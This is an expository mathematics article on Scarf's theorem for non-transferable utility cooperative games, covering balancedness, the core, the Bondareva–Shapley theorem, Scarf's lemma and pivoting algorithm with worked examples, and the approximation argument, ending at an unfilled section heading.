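# Scarf's theorem: when games without transferable utility have a nonempty core

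## Coalitions, the core and Scarf's balancedness condition

Scarf's theorem is a result in cooperative game theory, which studies what groups of players can achieve together without modelling their individual moves. The economist Herbert Scarf published it in 1967. It concerns agreements among players who are free to break up into smaller groups. An agreement is stable if no group, acting alone, could make all its members better off, and the core is the set of stable agreements. In some games the core is empty, so whatever the players agree on, some of them have reason to leave together. Scarf found a condition, balancedness, that guarantees a nonempty core.

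Olga Bondareva and Lloyd Shapley independently solved the same problem for games in which players can transfer payoff to one another freely. Scarf's version drops that assumption, which is often unrealistic. Bludov and Musin (2025), in *On Scarf's Theorem for Generalized Cooperative Games*, give the example of two people who work together when only one of them can receive the payment. That person has to pay a bank fee to share it, so part of the payoff is lost. Other benefits, such as the enjoyment of working with a particular colleague, cannot be transferred at all.

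### Players, payoffs and feasible sets

The players are numbered 1 to n, and N is the set of all of them. A *coalition* is any nonempty set of players, including a single player on their own and the grand coalition N. The shorthand 12 stands for the coalition of players 1 and 2. A *payoff vector* x = (x₁, …, xₙ) gives each player one number, and each player prefers a higher number.

A *non-transferable utility game*, or NTU game, assigns a *feasible set* V(S) to every coalition S. A vector of n payoffs, one per player, belongs to V(S) if the members of S can secure their own payoffs in it by acting alone, whatever the outsiders do. V(S) places no restriction on the outsiders' payoffs. Shapley and Vohra (1991) use the same convention in *On Kakutani's fixed point theorem, the K-K-M-S theorem and the core*. It puts all the feasible sets in the same space, so several of them can share a vector,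 and balancedness is a condition on such shared vectors.

In 1960 Robert Aumann and Bezalel Peleg introduced the idea of giving each coalition a set, where the older theory gave it a single number. In 1961 Aumann extended the theory of the core to this setting in *The Core of a Cooperative Game Without Side Payments*.

The bank fee shows why a single number cannot describe what a coalition can achieve. Suppose a client pays 10 units to player 1 for joint work, and the bank keeps a tenth of the first 5 units that player 1 passes on to player 2 and half of anything beyond that. The payoffs are (10, 0) if player 1 keeps everything, (5, 4.5) if player 1 passes on 5, and (0, 7) if player 1 passes on all 10, so the total depends on how the pair divides the money. With player 1's payoff on the horizontal axis and player 2's on the vertical, the best payoffs the pair can reach form a line from (10,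 0) to (5, 4.5) that bends there and continues less steeply to (0, 7). V(12) consists of this bent line and everything below it or to its left. If neither player can earn anything alone, V(1) is the half-plane on and to the left of the vertical axis, and V(2) is the half-plane on and below the horizontal axis.

Scarf's theorem assumes that each V(S) is nonempty and is not the whole space, so no coalition can give its members anything they like. Each V(S) is also assumed to be *closed*, meaning that it contains its boundary. This rules out a group that can share any total below 1 but not 1 itself. If N were such a group, it could improve on any agreement by sharing a slightly larger total, and the core would be empty for a trivial reason.

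Feasible sets are also *comprehensive*. If a coalition can secure a payoff vector, it can secure any vector that gives no member more, because players can always throw payoff away. A coalition that could give each member 3 but not 2 would violate this.

The remaining assumption is that V(S) is *bounded* above when restricted to payoffs that give every member at least what that member could secure alone. No coalition can then raise one member's payoff without limit while keeping the others at or above their solo level. This confines the search for a stable outcome to a box of finite size. Shapley and Vohra note that in a balanced game, the assumption holds for every coalition if it holds for N.

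The conditions do not include convexity. Aumann required it, and also required that two disjoint coalitions can jointly secure whatever they can secure separately. Shapley (1972), in *On Balanced Games Without Side Payments*, observes that both assumptions are natural in many applications but uses neither.

### Blocking and the core

A coalition S *blocks* a payoff vector x if V(S) contains a vector that gives every member of S strictly more than x does. The *core* is the set of payoff vectors in V(N) that no coalition blocks. Because feasible sets are comprehensive, S blocks x exactly when x lies in the interior of V(S). The core is therefore V(N) minus the interiors of all the feasible sets V(S), including that of V(N).

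In the bank example, the core is the whole bent line from (10, 0) to (0, 7). The pair can improve on any point below the line, and beyond either end one of the two would rather work alone.

Because a coalition blocks only if every member strictly gains, the core can include outcomes where one player could gain without making the other worse off. Suppose player 1 would lose 2 by working alone. The core then also includes the horizontal segment from (−2, 7) to (0, 7). Along it, player 1 could gain without making player 2 worse off, but player 2 cannot get more than 7, so the pair does not block. Aumann's drawing of a two-player core has similar horizontal and vertical segments. Recent applications such as *Optimally Selecting Representative Agents from a Metric Space* (2026) also require every member to gain strictly.

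A *transferable utility game*, or TU game, is the special case in which each coalition has one number, its *worth* v(S), to divide among its members as it likes. Its feasible set V(S) then contains every x whose coordinates for the members of S add up to at most v(S). Write x(S) for that sum. If x(S) falls short of v(S), the members can share out the difference and all gain. If it does not, any gain for one of them has to come from another. So S blocks x exactly when x(S) < v(S), and the core consists of the payoff vectors with

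x(N) = v(N), and x(S) ≥ v(S) for every coalition S.

According to Aumann, von Neumann and Morgenstern used the core in their work, but Donald Gillies was the first to define it explicitly. *Core stability in cooperative games* traces that definition to Gillies's 1953 Princeton thesis, while *On the Nonemptiness of the Core* (2026) cites Shapley (1955) and Gillies (1959).

### Dividing a sum among three players

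Three players can divide an amount K if they all agree. Any two can secure a total of 1 without the third, and a player alone gets nothing. Payoff is transferable. For which K is there a stable division?

Suppose K = 1 and players 1 and 2 have agreed on (0.5, 0.5, 0). Player 3 offers player 2 a better deal, and they move to (0, 0.6, 0.4). Player 1, left with nothing, offers player 3 more, and they move to (0.4, 0, 0.6). Player 2 then offers player 1 an even split, which returns them to (0.5, 0.5, 0). Each move makes both players in the new pair strictly better off, so the cycle can repeat forever.

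No cleverer proposal would end it. A core vector has to satisfy three inequalities, one for each pair:

x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1, x₁ + x₃ ≥ 1, x₂ + x₃ ≥ 1.

Each player appears in two of the three inequalities xᵢ + xⱼ ≥ 1, so adding them gives 2(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) ≥ 3. The three payoffs add up to K, so K must be at least 3/2. This condition is also sufficient, because when K ≥ 3/2 an equal division gives each pair 2K/3, which is at least 1. The core is therefore nonempty exactly when K ≥ 3/2. When K = 3/2, it contains only the vector (1/2, 1/2, 1/2).

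For K between 1 and 3/2, the core is empty even though the three players together produce at least as much as any pair, and at least as much as they would if split into separate groups. Comparing N only with its partitions into disjoint groups is therefore too weak a test, because it leaves out the overlapping pairs that make the core empty.

A game can have a nonempty core even if one of its subgames has an empty core. Shapley and Shubik (1968), in *On Market Games*, add a fourth player to the division game with K = 1. Any three players are worth 1 and all four are worth 2. A pair is worth 1, unless it includes player 4, in which case it is worth nothing. The division (1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 1/2) is in the core, since every pair receives 1 and every trio receives 3/2. Without player 4, the other three are playing the original division game, which has no stable division.

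### Balanced collections

Adding the three inequalities worked because the pairs 12, 13 and 23 cover every player equally often. Balancedness generalizes this by allowing unequal weights. A collection of coalitions is *balanced* if each coalition S in it can be given a nonnegative weight λ(S) so that, for each player, the weights of the coalitions containing that player sum to 1.

The three pairs are balanced with weight 1/2 each. Any partition of the players is also balanced, with all weights equal to 1, so Shapley and Shubik regard balanced collections as generalized partitions. Their example with four players is {12, 13, 14, 234}, with weights 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 and 2/3. Player 1 belongs to the three coalitions of weight 1/3, and each of the others belongs to one of these and to 234, so each player's weights sum to 1. The collection {12, 13} is not balanced, because player 2 needs weight 1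 on 12 and player 3 needs weight 1 on 13, which gives player 1 a total of 2.

Weights may be zero, so a balanced collection stays balanced when one adds coalitions to it. Only the *minimal* balanced collections matter, those from which one cannot remove a coalition without losing balance. A minimal collection has at most n members and only one possible set of weights (Shapley 1972). With three players there are six minimal collections: the five partitions (counting N by itself as one) and {12, 13, 23}.

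The weights can be read as shares of time. Each player has one unit of time, and a coalition runs at level λ(S) if each of its members gives it that share. A collection is balanced when the players can spend all of their time on its coalitions. In the division game, if a unit is eight hours, the pair 12 can work together for four hours, then 13 for four, then 23 for four. Each player has then worked eight hours, and each pair, running at half level, has earned half of its worth, for a total of 3/2. Bludov and Musin attribute the more general interpretation in terms of resources to Danilov. Shapley and Shubik give a similar interpretation, in which players devote fractions of themselves to different coalitions.

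Balancedness can also be tested geometrically, using a simplex with one corner for each player (a triangle for three players, a tetrahedron for four). The centre of a coalition is the average of its members' corners. A collection is balanced exactly when the centre of the whole simplex lies in the convex hull of its coalitions' centres. This follows from rescaling the weights. If the weights λ(S) balance the collection, multiplying each by the size of S and dividing by n gives new weights that add up to 1, and the average of the coalitions' centres under these new weights is the centre of the simplex.

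In the triangle, the centres of the three pairs are the midpoints of the sides. These midpoints form a smaller triangle that contains the centre of the original, so the pairs are balanced. The segment joining the midpoints for 12 and 13 misses the centre, so those two pairs alone are not balanced. For {12, 13, 14, 234} in the tetrahedron, the rescaled weights are 1/6 on each pair and 1/2 on the trio. The tetrahedron's centre therefore lies halfway between the centre of face 234 and the average of the midpoints of the three edges that meet at corner 1.

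### The Bondareva–Shapley theorem

A TU game is *balanced* if every balanced collection, with weights λ(S), satisfies

Σ λ(S) v(S) ≤ v(N).

If the balancing weights are read as fractions of time, balancedness means that the players cannot produce more by dividing their time among coalitions than N can produce. By the Bondareva–Shapley theorem, a TU game has a nonempty core if and only if it is balanced. Bondareva published the theorem in 1962 and 1963, and Shapley followed in 1967 with *On balanced sets and cores*.

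The proof of one direction uses the same addition as in the division game. Let x be in the core, so that v(S) ≤ x(S) for every S. Multiplying each inequality by λ(S) and adding over the collection gives Σ λ(S)v(S) ≤ Σ λ(S)x(S). Each player's payoff appears on the right with total weight 1, so the right side is x(N), which equals v(N).

To prove the other direction, Bondareva used linear programming duality. The smallest total x(N) for which x(S) ≥ v(S) for every coalition S smaller than N equals, by duality, the largest value of Σ λ(S) v(S) over balanced weights on those coalitions. If the game is balanced, that value is at most v(N), so v(N) is enough to satisfy every coalition. In the division game the smallest sufficient total is 3/2.

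The test also gives exact thresholds in asymmetric games. In an example from Bludov and Musin, three players face losses. Alone, they lose 10, 15 and 20. Players 1 and 2 together lose 22, players 1 and 3 lose 28, and players 2 and 3 lose 32. All three together lose 35, and sharing that loss as 8, 12 and 15 is stable. If the players split into separate groups, their total loss is 42, 43, 42 or 45, depending on the split. Weighting each pair by one half gives a lower total, (22 + 28 + 32)/2 = 41, so with the other losses fixed, the core is nonempty exactly when the joint loss is at most 41. At 41, the only stable division is 9, 13 and 19, and each pair loses exactly what it would lose without the third player.

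With four players the gap between partitions and balanced collections can be wider. Let the coalitions 12, 13, 14 and 234 be worth 3 each, and all other coalitions except N be worth 0. Any two of the four valuable coalitions share a member, so a partition can contain only one of them, and comparing N with partitions requires only that N be worth at least 3. Shapley and Shubik's weights, 1/3 on each pair and 2/3 on 234, raise the requirement to 1 + 1 + 1 + 2 = 5. A worth of 5 is also sufficient, because player 1 can take 2 and the others 1 each.

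### Scarf's theorem

Without transferable utility, a coalition S has a set V(S) of feasible payoff vectors instead of a single worth that can be multiplied by a weight, so Scarf's definition replaces the inequality with a condition on these sets. An NTU game is *balanced* if, for every balanced collection, any payoff vector that lies in V(S) for every coalition S in the collection also lies in V(N). The definition uses the weights only to determine which collections are balanced.

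The balancing weights can still be read as fractions of time. Suppose a payoff vector x is feasible for each coalition in a balanced collection. The players could then divide their time among these coalitions, and each player i would receive utility at the same rate xᵢ in every coalition they join. In a balanced game, the grand coalition N can achieve x directly.

**Scarf's theorem.** Every balanced NTU game has a nonempty core.

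*The core of an N person game* (Scarf 1965) circulated as a discussion paper of the Cowles Foundation at Yale two years before it appeared in *Econometrica*. The original proof is a finite algorithm, and Shapley later gave another using coverings of a simplex. Both lead to a payoff vector that no coalition blocks and that every coalition in some balanced collection can secure. Such a vector exists in every NTU game, and balancedness is needed only to show that the vector lies in V(N) and hence in the core. In the division game the vector is (1/2, 1/2, 1/2). No pair blocks it and each pair can secure it, but the three players together cannot when K = 1.

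For TU games the two definitions of balance agree. Suppose first that the inequalities Σ λ(S) v(S) ≤ v(N) hold, and take a vector x that is feasible for every coalition of a balanced collection. Then x(S) ≤ v(S) for each S in the collection. Multiplying by the weights λ(S) and adding gives x(N) ≤ Σ λ(S) v(S) ≤ v(N), so x is in V(N), as Scarf's definition requires.

Now suppose Scarf's condition holds, and take a minimal balanced collection. Since its weights are unique, the equations x(S) = v(S), one for each coalition in it, have a solution. (In the game of losses, the solution for the three pairs was −9, −13 and −19.) This solution is feasible for every coalition in the collection, so by Scarf's condition it is feasible for N. Therefore v(N) ≥ x(N) = Σ λ(S) v(S), which is the Bondareva–Shapley inequality for minimal collections. The inequality for any other balanced collection follows,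 because its weights are an average of the weights of minimal collections.

Bondareva and Shapley's condition is necessary and sufficient for a TU game to have a nonempty core, but Scarf's condition for NTU games is only sufficient. Shapley and Shubik remarked in 1968 that some NTU games with cores are not balanced, and *Linear Production Games with Non-transferable Utilities* (2025) refers to Billera's 1970 work on the point. The proof of necessity for TU games adds up the payoffs in a core vector and uses a bound on their sum to determine what the grand coalition N can achieve. This argument fails for NTU games because the sum of payoffs doesn't determine what a coalition can achieve. N may be unable to secure one vector that a balanced collection supports but still able to secure another that no coalition blocks. Duality can still be used to prove sufficiency, however, and *Linear Duality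 and Its Nonlinear Extension via Topological Covering Theorems* (2026) derives Scarf's theorem from a nonlinear extension of the linear result.

### Changing the scale of a player's payoff

Scarf's condition has an advantage over the Bondareva–Shapley inequalities even in games that start out with transferable payoff. In the division game with K = 3/2, suppose we record player 3's payoff as its cube, y₃ = x₃³. Player 3 ranks all outcomes as before, but the pair 13 can now secure exactly the payoffs for which x₁ plus the cube root of y₃ is at most 1. The frontier of this set runs from (1, 0) through (1/2, 1/8) to (0, 1) and curves towards the origin, so the set is not convex. The game no longer has the form of a TU game, so we cannot write down the Bondareva–Shapley inequalities for it.

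The rescaling preserves Scarf's condition. A vector belonged to several feasible sets before the change exactly when its rescaled version belongs to the rescaled sets, so if N could secure every vector common to those sets before, it still can. The rescaling also preserves blocking, because a strictly increasing scale preserves strict inequalities. The old core vector (1/2, 1/2, 1/2) becomes (1/2, 1/2, 1/8), which is the only vector in the new core.

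The same holds for any continuous increasing rescaling, and each player can have a different one. The theorem therefore doesn't require comparing one player's gain with another's loss. Shapley's 1972 paper makes this point in passing when it sets convexity aside, since the argument there deals "only with the ordinal and topological structure" of the payoff space, that is, with which payoffs are higher and which are close together.

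## A three-player pairing game solved by Scarf's lemma

Scarf's original proof rests on a lemma about two matrices and an algorithm for finding the solution whose existence the lemma establishes. The whole calculation can be done by hand for a small game. Suppose three players can work in pairs. Pair 12 yields 2 to player 1 and 1 to player 2. Pair 23 yields 2 to player 2 and 1 to player 3. Pair 31 yields 2 to player 3 and 1 to player 1. A player alone gets 0, and players cannot transfer payoffs. Each player's favourite partner prefers the third player.

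The feasible set V(12) contains every vector with x₁ ≤ 2 and x₂ ≤ 1, and the other two pairs have sets of the same shape. The game is *finitely generated*, meaning that each coalition has a finite list of payoff vectors and can secure those vectors and everything below them. Here each list has one vector. We can leave V(N), the set of payoff vectors the three players can achieve together, unspecified for now because the algorithm does not use it.

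### The lemma

Let A and C be matrices with n rows and m columns, where m is larger than n, and let b be a vector of n positive numbers. They must satisfy three conditions.

- The first n columns of A form the identity matrix.
- The solutions x ≥ 0 of Ax = b form a bounded set.
- In row i of C, the entry in column i is the smallest, and the entries in the rest of the first n columns are the largest. In symbols, cᵢᵢ ≤ cᵢₖ ≤ cᵢⱼ whenever k > n, j ≤ n and j ≠ i.

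**Scarf's lemma.** There is then a set J of n columns such that

1. Ax = b has a solution x ≥ 0 that is zero outside J, and
2. for every column k there is a row i with cᵢₖ ≤ cᵢⱼ for all j in J.

*Complexity of Scarf's Lemma and Related Problems* (Kintali, 2008) states the lemma in this form. The condition on A concerns weights, as in linear programming, while the condition on C only compares entries within a row. If uᵢ is the smallest entry of row i among the columns in J, the condition on C means that no column of C exceeds u in every row. When the entries are payoffs, this is close to saying that no coalition can give every member i more than uᵢ.

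### The matrices for the pairing game

Biró and Fleiner, in *Fractional solutions for capacitated NTU-games, with applications to stable matchings*, show how to turn any finitely generated game into such matrices. Each matrix has one row per player. The first n columns represent the individual players, and each further column represents one payoff vector of one larger coalition. Each column of A has a 1 for every member of its coalition and a 0 for everyone else, and b is a vector of ones.

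| A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 12 | 23 | 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Player 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Player 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The solutions x ≥ 0 of Ax = b are therefore exactly the balancing weights. No weight can exceed 1, so the solutions form a bounded set, as the lemma requires.

The matrix C records payoffs. In the column for a pair, each member's entry is that member's payoff, and the outsider's entry is a number M larger than any payoff in the game. In the column for a player alone, that player's entry is 0 and the other two players' entries are 2M.

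The entries M ensure that only a member's row can satisfy the lemma's condition for a coalition's column, provided that every uᵢ is below M. If column 12 had a 0 in row 3 instead, row 3 could satisfy the condition for that column, although player 3 has no say in whether players 1 and 2 work together. The larger entries 2M give C the ordering that the lemma requires and that the algorithm needs to start.

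Each row now contains 2M twice, but the algorithm requires distinct entries. Setting M = 3 and replacing the two equal entries with 5 and 4 gives the following matrix.

| C | 1 | 2 | 3 | 12 | 23 | 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 0 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Player 2 | 5 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Player 3 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Faenza, He and Sethuraman (2023) use this same matrix to illustrate the lemma in *Scarf's algorithm and stable marriages*. Only the order of the entries within each row matters, so 5 and 4 work as well as any other large numbers. For the same reason, rescaling a player's payoffs does not affect the algorithm.

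Ties between actual payoffs are also harmless. If a player is indifferent between two coalitions, one can break the tie either way. An entry that is no larger than another after the tie-break was no larger before it, and a coalition blocks only if every member strictly gains.

### Two kinds of pivot

A set of three columns is a *feasible basis* if the columns are linearly independent and Ax = b has a solution x ≥ 0 that uses only those columns. It is an *ordinal basis* if it satisfies the lemma's condition on C. The lemma guarantees that some set is both. The algorithm keeps one set of each kind, with two columns in common, and changes them in turn until they coincide.

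The *cardinal pivot* changes the feasible basis by an ordinary step of the simplex method. It brings in the column that belongs to the ordinal basis but not to the feasible one. The weight on this column rises from zero, and the other weights adjust so that each player's total stays the same. When one of these other weights reaches zero, its column leaves the feasible basis.

The *ordinal pivot* then replaces the same column in the ordinal basis. Each column of an ordinal basis contains the smallest entry of exactly one row, because there are as many columns as rows and a column containing no row's smallest entry would exceed u in every row, which the definition forbids. The pivot uses this property to find the new column in three steps.

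1. Removing a column leaves one row without its smallest entry. The next smallest entry in that row takes over.
2. The column containing this entry already contained the smallest entry of some other row, so it now contains two. Call that other row the reference row.
3. The new column has to take over the reference row. It must exceed the current smallest entries in all the other rows, and among the columns that do, the algorithm chooses the one with the largest entry in the reference row.

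We can think of u as a list of demands, one for each player. An ordinal pivot raises the demand of the player whose smallest entry has left, lowers the demand of the player in the reference row, and leaves all other demands unchanged (Chandrasekaran, Faenza and colleagues, 2024, *Scarf's Algorithm on Arborescence Hypergraphs*).

### The algorithm on the pairing game

With b = (1, 1, 1), two weights would reach zero at the same time in the first pivot, and the rule would not determine which column leaves. The usual remedy is to change b slightly, so we use b = (1, 1.01, 1.02).

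The feasible basis starts as {1, 2, 3}, with every player alone. The ordinal basis starts as columns 2, 3 and 23, where 23 is the pair column with the largest entry in row 1. The smallest entries in its rows are (3, 0, 0), so player 1 demands more than any pair can give, and players 2 and 3 demand only what they have alone. The table gives the weights in brackets.

| Stage | Feasible basis | Ordinal basis | u |
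|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 (1), 2 (1.01), 3 (1.02) | 2, 3, 23 | (3, 0, 0) |
| After one round | 1 (1), 3 (0.01), 23 (1.01) | 3, 23, 31 | (1, 2, 0) |
| After two rounds | 1 (0.99), 23 (1.01), 31 (0.01) | 12, 23, 31 | (1, 1, 1) |
| End | 12 (0.495), 23 (0.515), 31 (0.505) | 12, 23, 31 | (1, 1, 1) |

In the first round, column 23 enters the feasible basis. As its weight rises, players 2 and 3 spend less time alone. Player 2's time alone reaches zero first, when the weight is 1.01, so column 2 leaves both bases. Columns 3 and 23 remain in the ordinal basis, and the smallest entries in rows 1, 2 and 3 are now 3, 2 and 0. Column 23, which already contained the smallest entry of row 1, now also contains that of row 2, so row 1 is the reference row. A new column has to exceed 2 in row 2 and 0 in row 3. Columns 1 and 31 both do, and column 31 enters the ordinal basis because it has the larger entry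 in row 1. Player 2's demand has risen from 0 to 2, and player 1's has fallen from 3 to 1.

In the next round, column 31 enters the feasible basis. It uses time that players 1 and 3 have alone, and player 3 has only 0.01 of that time left, so column 3 leaves. In the remaining columns, 23 and 31, the smallest entries in rows 1, 2 and 3 are 1, 2 and 1. Column 23 now contains the smallest entries of both rows 2 and 3, and row 2 is the reference row. A new column has to exceed 1 in rows 1 and 3. Columns 2 and 12 qualify, and 12 enters because it has the larger entry in row 2. The ordinal basis is now {12, 23, 31}, with u = (1, 1, 1).

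In the one remaining cardinal pivot, column 12 enters. For each unit of weight it gains, the weight on 23 falls by one unit to keep player 2's total fixed, and the weight on 31 rises by one unit to keep player 3's total fixed. Player 1's time alone therefore falls by two units. It reaches zero when the weight on 12 reaches 0.495, so column 1 leaves and the two bases coincide.

Restoring b = (1, 1, 1) changes the weight on each of the three pairs to 1/2. The algorithm returns these weights and the vector (1, 1, 1).

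A different change to b can change the steps the algorithm takes. With b = (1, 1.02, 1.01), column 3 leaves first and the demands go from (3, 0, 0) to (2, 0, 1) and then to (1, 1, 1), the same answer as before. In other games, the answer can depend on the change to b. Biró and Fleiner tried the algorithm on an example with three couples and two single doctors applying to eight hospitals with one post each. One small change to b led to a solution with weights of one half, and another led to the only stable assignment.

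### Why the path never repeats and must end

The algorithm has no measure of progress, and the demands rise and fall as it runs. It ends because of how its states are connected, which Kintali presents as a path in a graph. The states are the feasible bases that contain column 1 and the ordinal bases that do not. A feasible basis is linked to an ordinal basis if they share all but one column, with column 1 in the feasible basis replaced by some other column in the ordinal basis. The algorithm moves along these links.

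If an ordinal basis on the path is not yet feasible, bringing its extra column into a neighbouring feasible basis forces out exactly one column and leads to exactly one other feasible basis. The state therefore has two neighbours.

If a feasible basis on the path is not ordinal, removing column 1 leaves n − 1 columns that have exactly two completions to an ordinal basis, so it also has two neighbours. The starting basis {1, 2, 3} is an exception, since columns 2 and 3 have only one completion. The only other exceptions are the solutions, which are the sets that are both feasible and ordinal.

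A path that starts at a state with one neighbour and passes through states with two can never return to a state it has visited, because the first state it revisited would need an additional neighbour. There are only finitely many sets of columns (20 in the pairing game), so the path must stop, and it can stop only at a solution. In the pairing game, the path visits six states.

The small change to b ensures that a cardinal pivot never produces a tie, which the argument requires. If the change is small enough, any basis that is feasible for the changed b is also feasible for the original b, so the answer carries over.

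Every other path in the graph has two ends or none, so the number of solutions is odd. *On a lemma of Scarf* (Aharoni and Fleiner, 2003) traces this parity argument to the same source as Sperner's lemma. The topological proofs of Scarf's theorem use Sperner's lemma, which is a result on labelled triangulations.

Shapley describes Scarf's proof as a descendant of the procedure that Carlton Lemke and Joseph Howson published in 1964 for finding equilibria of two-player noncooperative games, and Scarf cites a 1965 paper by Lemke on the subject. Like Scarf's method, the Lemke–Howson procedure drops one of the conditions for a solution, follows the only path along which the others hold, and stops when the dropped condition holds too. It alternates between two systems of linear inequalities; Scarf kept one and replaced the other with an ordering.

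Kintali proved that finding the lemma's solution is PPAD-complete, which makes it as hard in general as computing a Nash equilibrium. Csáji (2026), in *Finding Integral Stable Matchings is PPAD-Complete*, showed that the problem remains this hard even in some games that always have a solution in whole numbers.

### From the lemma's solution to the core

The vector (1, 1, 1) has the two properties that the proof of Scarf's theorem needs. No pair blocks it, because one member of each pair gets only 1 (player 2 in pair 12, player 3 in pair 23 and player 1 in pair 31). Every pair can also secure it, because both members of each pair get at least 1.

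The same reasoning works in any finitely generated game. Let x be the weights and u the demands that the algorithm returns.

1. Each player's weights sum to 1, so each player i belongs to some coalition with positive weight. The demand uᵢ is at most what that coalition pays player i, so it is less than M.
2. Take any payoff vector that any coalition S smaller than N can offer. By the lemma, some row i has an entry in that column no larger than uᵢ. This entry is below M, so i is a member of S and does not strictly gain. S therefore cannot block u.
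3. Every coalition with positive weight pays each of its members i at least uᵢ, so u lies in its feasible set. If a coalition appears with several payoff vectors, add up its weights. These coalitions form a balanced collection.
4. If the game is balanced, u therefore lies in V(N).

If the grand coalition N can still give everyone more than u, we raise all payoffs by the same amount until the vector reaches the boundary of V(N). No smaller coalition could block u, so none can block the new vector, which gives every player more. N cannot block it either, so it is in the core.

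In the pairing game, what remains to check is whether the three players together can secure (1, 1, 1).

If the weights are read as shares of time, each player spends half the time with each partner. Biró and Fleiner point out that every pair then has a member who does not want to spend more time in it. Players 1 and 2 do not extend their time together because player 2 spends the other half of the time with player 3, for a higher payoff. In the same way, player 3 limits pair 23 and player 1 limits pair 31.

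Each player then earns an average of 1.5 per unit of time, but u assigns each player only 1, the lower of the player's two payoffs, because each pair must be able to secure u on its own.

### Three versions of the grand coalition

Suppose first that all three players together can only split into a pair and a single player. V(N) then consists of (2, 1, 0), (0, 2, 1), (1, 0, 2) and everything below them. The core is empty, and the pairs can outbid one another forever, as in the division game. Players 2 and 3 move from (2, 1, 0) to (0, 2, 1), players 3 and 1 then move to (1, 0, 2), and players 1 and 2 return to (2, 1, 0). The vector (1, 1, 1) is not in V(N), because in any split one player works alone and gets nothing.

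Aharoni and Fleiner give this three-way cycle as the standard example of a matching problem with no stable solution. If only pairs can form and no player is indifferent between two partners, the lemma's weights can always be chosen from 0, 1/2 and 1. Aharoni and Fleiner cite a theorem of Jimmy Tan showing that a stable pairing then exists exactly when the pairs with weight 1/2 contain no cycle of odd length.

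A fourth player can therefore restore stability. Let pairs 12, 23, 34 and 41 each give 2 to the player named first and 1 to the other. If players 1 and 2 work together and players 3 and 4 do too, players 1 and 3 have their favourite partners, so player 3 won't leave to join player 2 and player 1 won't leave to join player 4. Odd cycles also cannot arise when every pair has one player from each of two groups, such as workers and firms. David Gale and Shapley proved in 1962 that such markets always have a stable matching.

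Now suppose the three players also have a joint project that pays each of them 1, which adds (1, 1, 1) to V(N). To show that the game is balanced, we only need to check the minimal balanced collections. A vector that both pair 12 and player 3 alone can secure lies below (2, 1, 0), which is in V(N), and the other partitions work the same way. A vector that all three pairs can secure gives each player at most 1, so it lies below (1, 1, 1). The game is therefore balanced, and its core contains only (1, 1, 1).

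In the remaining version, the joint project gives (2, 0, 1). The vector (1, 1, 1) is again outside V(N), because no arrangement gives all three players something. All three pairs can secure it and N cannot, so the game is not balanced. Yet (2, 0, 1) is in the core. Player 2 gets nothing and would like to pair with either of the others, but neither would gain. Player 1 already receives 2, the most that pair 12 could give, and player 3 already receives the 1 that pair 23 could give. Pair 31 would give player 1 only 1.

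These conclusions hold without the exact ties. If the joint project yields (2.5, 0, 1.5), each pair has a member who would strictly lose by leaving, and the game is still not balanced.

Scarf's condition misses this core because it tests only one of several vectors that would do. To keep pair 12 from blocking, a vector has to give player 1 at least 2 or player 2 at least 1, and the other pairs impose similar conditions. Working through the combinations leaves four minimal vectors that no pair or single player blocks:

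(1, 1, 1), (2, 0, 1), (1, 2, 0) and (0, 1, 2).

The core of the pairing game is nonempty exactly when N can secure at least one of these vectors. Only (1, 1, 1) is supported by a balanced collection. The algorithm reached (1, 2, 0) after one round and continued because the coalitions that can secure that vector are not balanced. The coalitions that can secure (2, 0, 1) are 12, 23 and player 2 alone. They are not balanced either, because players 1 and 3 each need weight 1 on their pair, which gives player 2 a total weight of at least 2.

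The three versions cannot be distinguished by total payoff, because every vector listed for V(N), including (1, 1, 1) and (2, 0, 1), adds up to 3. If the players could transfer payoff, each pair and N would be worth 3. The core would then be empty in all three versions, because the Bondareva–Shapley condition requires N to be worth at least 4.5. In the pairing game, the ban on transfers makes agreement easier, because a player who wants to break up an agreement cannot compensate a reluctant partner for joining.

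### From finite lists to all games

In most games, coalitions can choose among infinitely many payoff vectors. For example, two players who share a total of 1 can divide it in any proportion, so no matrix with finitely many columns can list all the divisions. Scarf approximated such games by finitely generated ones. Billera (1968) gives the full argument in *On Cores and Bargaining Sets for n-Person Cooperative Games Without Side Payments*, in a version that also covers unequal weights inside coalitions.

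Let r₁, r₂, r₃, … be a list of the rational numbers. In the kth approximating game, each coalition S of intermediate size (neither a single player nor N) keeps only the payoff vectors in V(S) whose coordinates for its members are among the first k numbers, and everything below those vectors. If r₁ is low enough, every coalition keeps at least one vector. Single players and N keep their original sets.

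Each approximating game is finitely generated. It is also balanced if the original game is, because only the smaller coalitions have lost options. By the lemma, it has a core vector xᵏ. These vectors all lie in V(N) and give each player at least what they can secure alone, so they lie in a closed, bounded region. Some subsequence therefore converges to a vector x in V(N).

Suppose a coalition S could block x with some vector y. Its members get strictly more in y than in x, so one can lower their payoffs slightly to rational numbers that are still above those in x. The approximating games include this lowered vector from some point on. Far enough along the subsequence, xᵏ is also so close to x that every member of S gets more in the lowered vector than in xᵏ. S would then block xᵏ in the approximating game, which contradicts xᵏ being in that game's core. Therefore no coalition blocks x.

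In the division game with K = 3/2, taking the limit of ever finer divisions removes some vectors from the core. Suppose that each pair can divide its total of 1 only in thirds. The vector (2/3, 1/3, 1/2) is then in the core. Players 2 and 3 receive only 5/6 between them, but no division in thirds gives player 2 more than 1/3 and player 3 more than 1/2. If they can divide in twelfths, they can block the vector by taking 5/12 and 7/12.

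In general, if each pair can divide its total only in steps of 1/k, every pair must receive at least 1 − 1/k in a core vector. Since the three payoffs add up to 3/2, no player can get more than 1/2 + 1/k or less than 1/2 − 2/k. As the steps shrink, both bounds approach 1/2, so the core vectors approach (1/2, 1/2, 1/2), the only core vector of the original game.

The limit argument proves that a core vector exists, but at any finite stage the algorithm gives only an approximation. Van der Heyden, in *A Path Following Procedure for Finding a Point in the Core*, later gave a procedure that follows a path through the original feasible sets without approximating games.

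## Proving the theorem with coverings and fixed points

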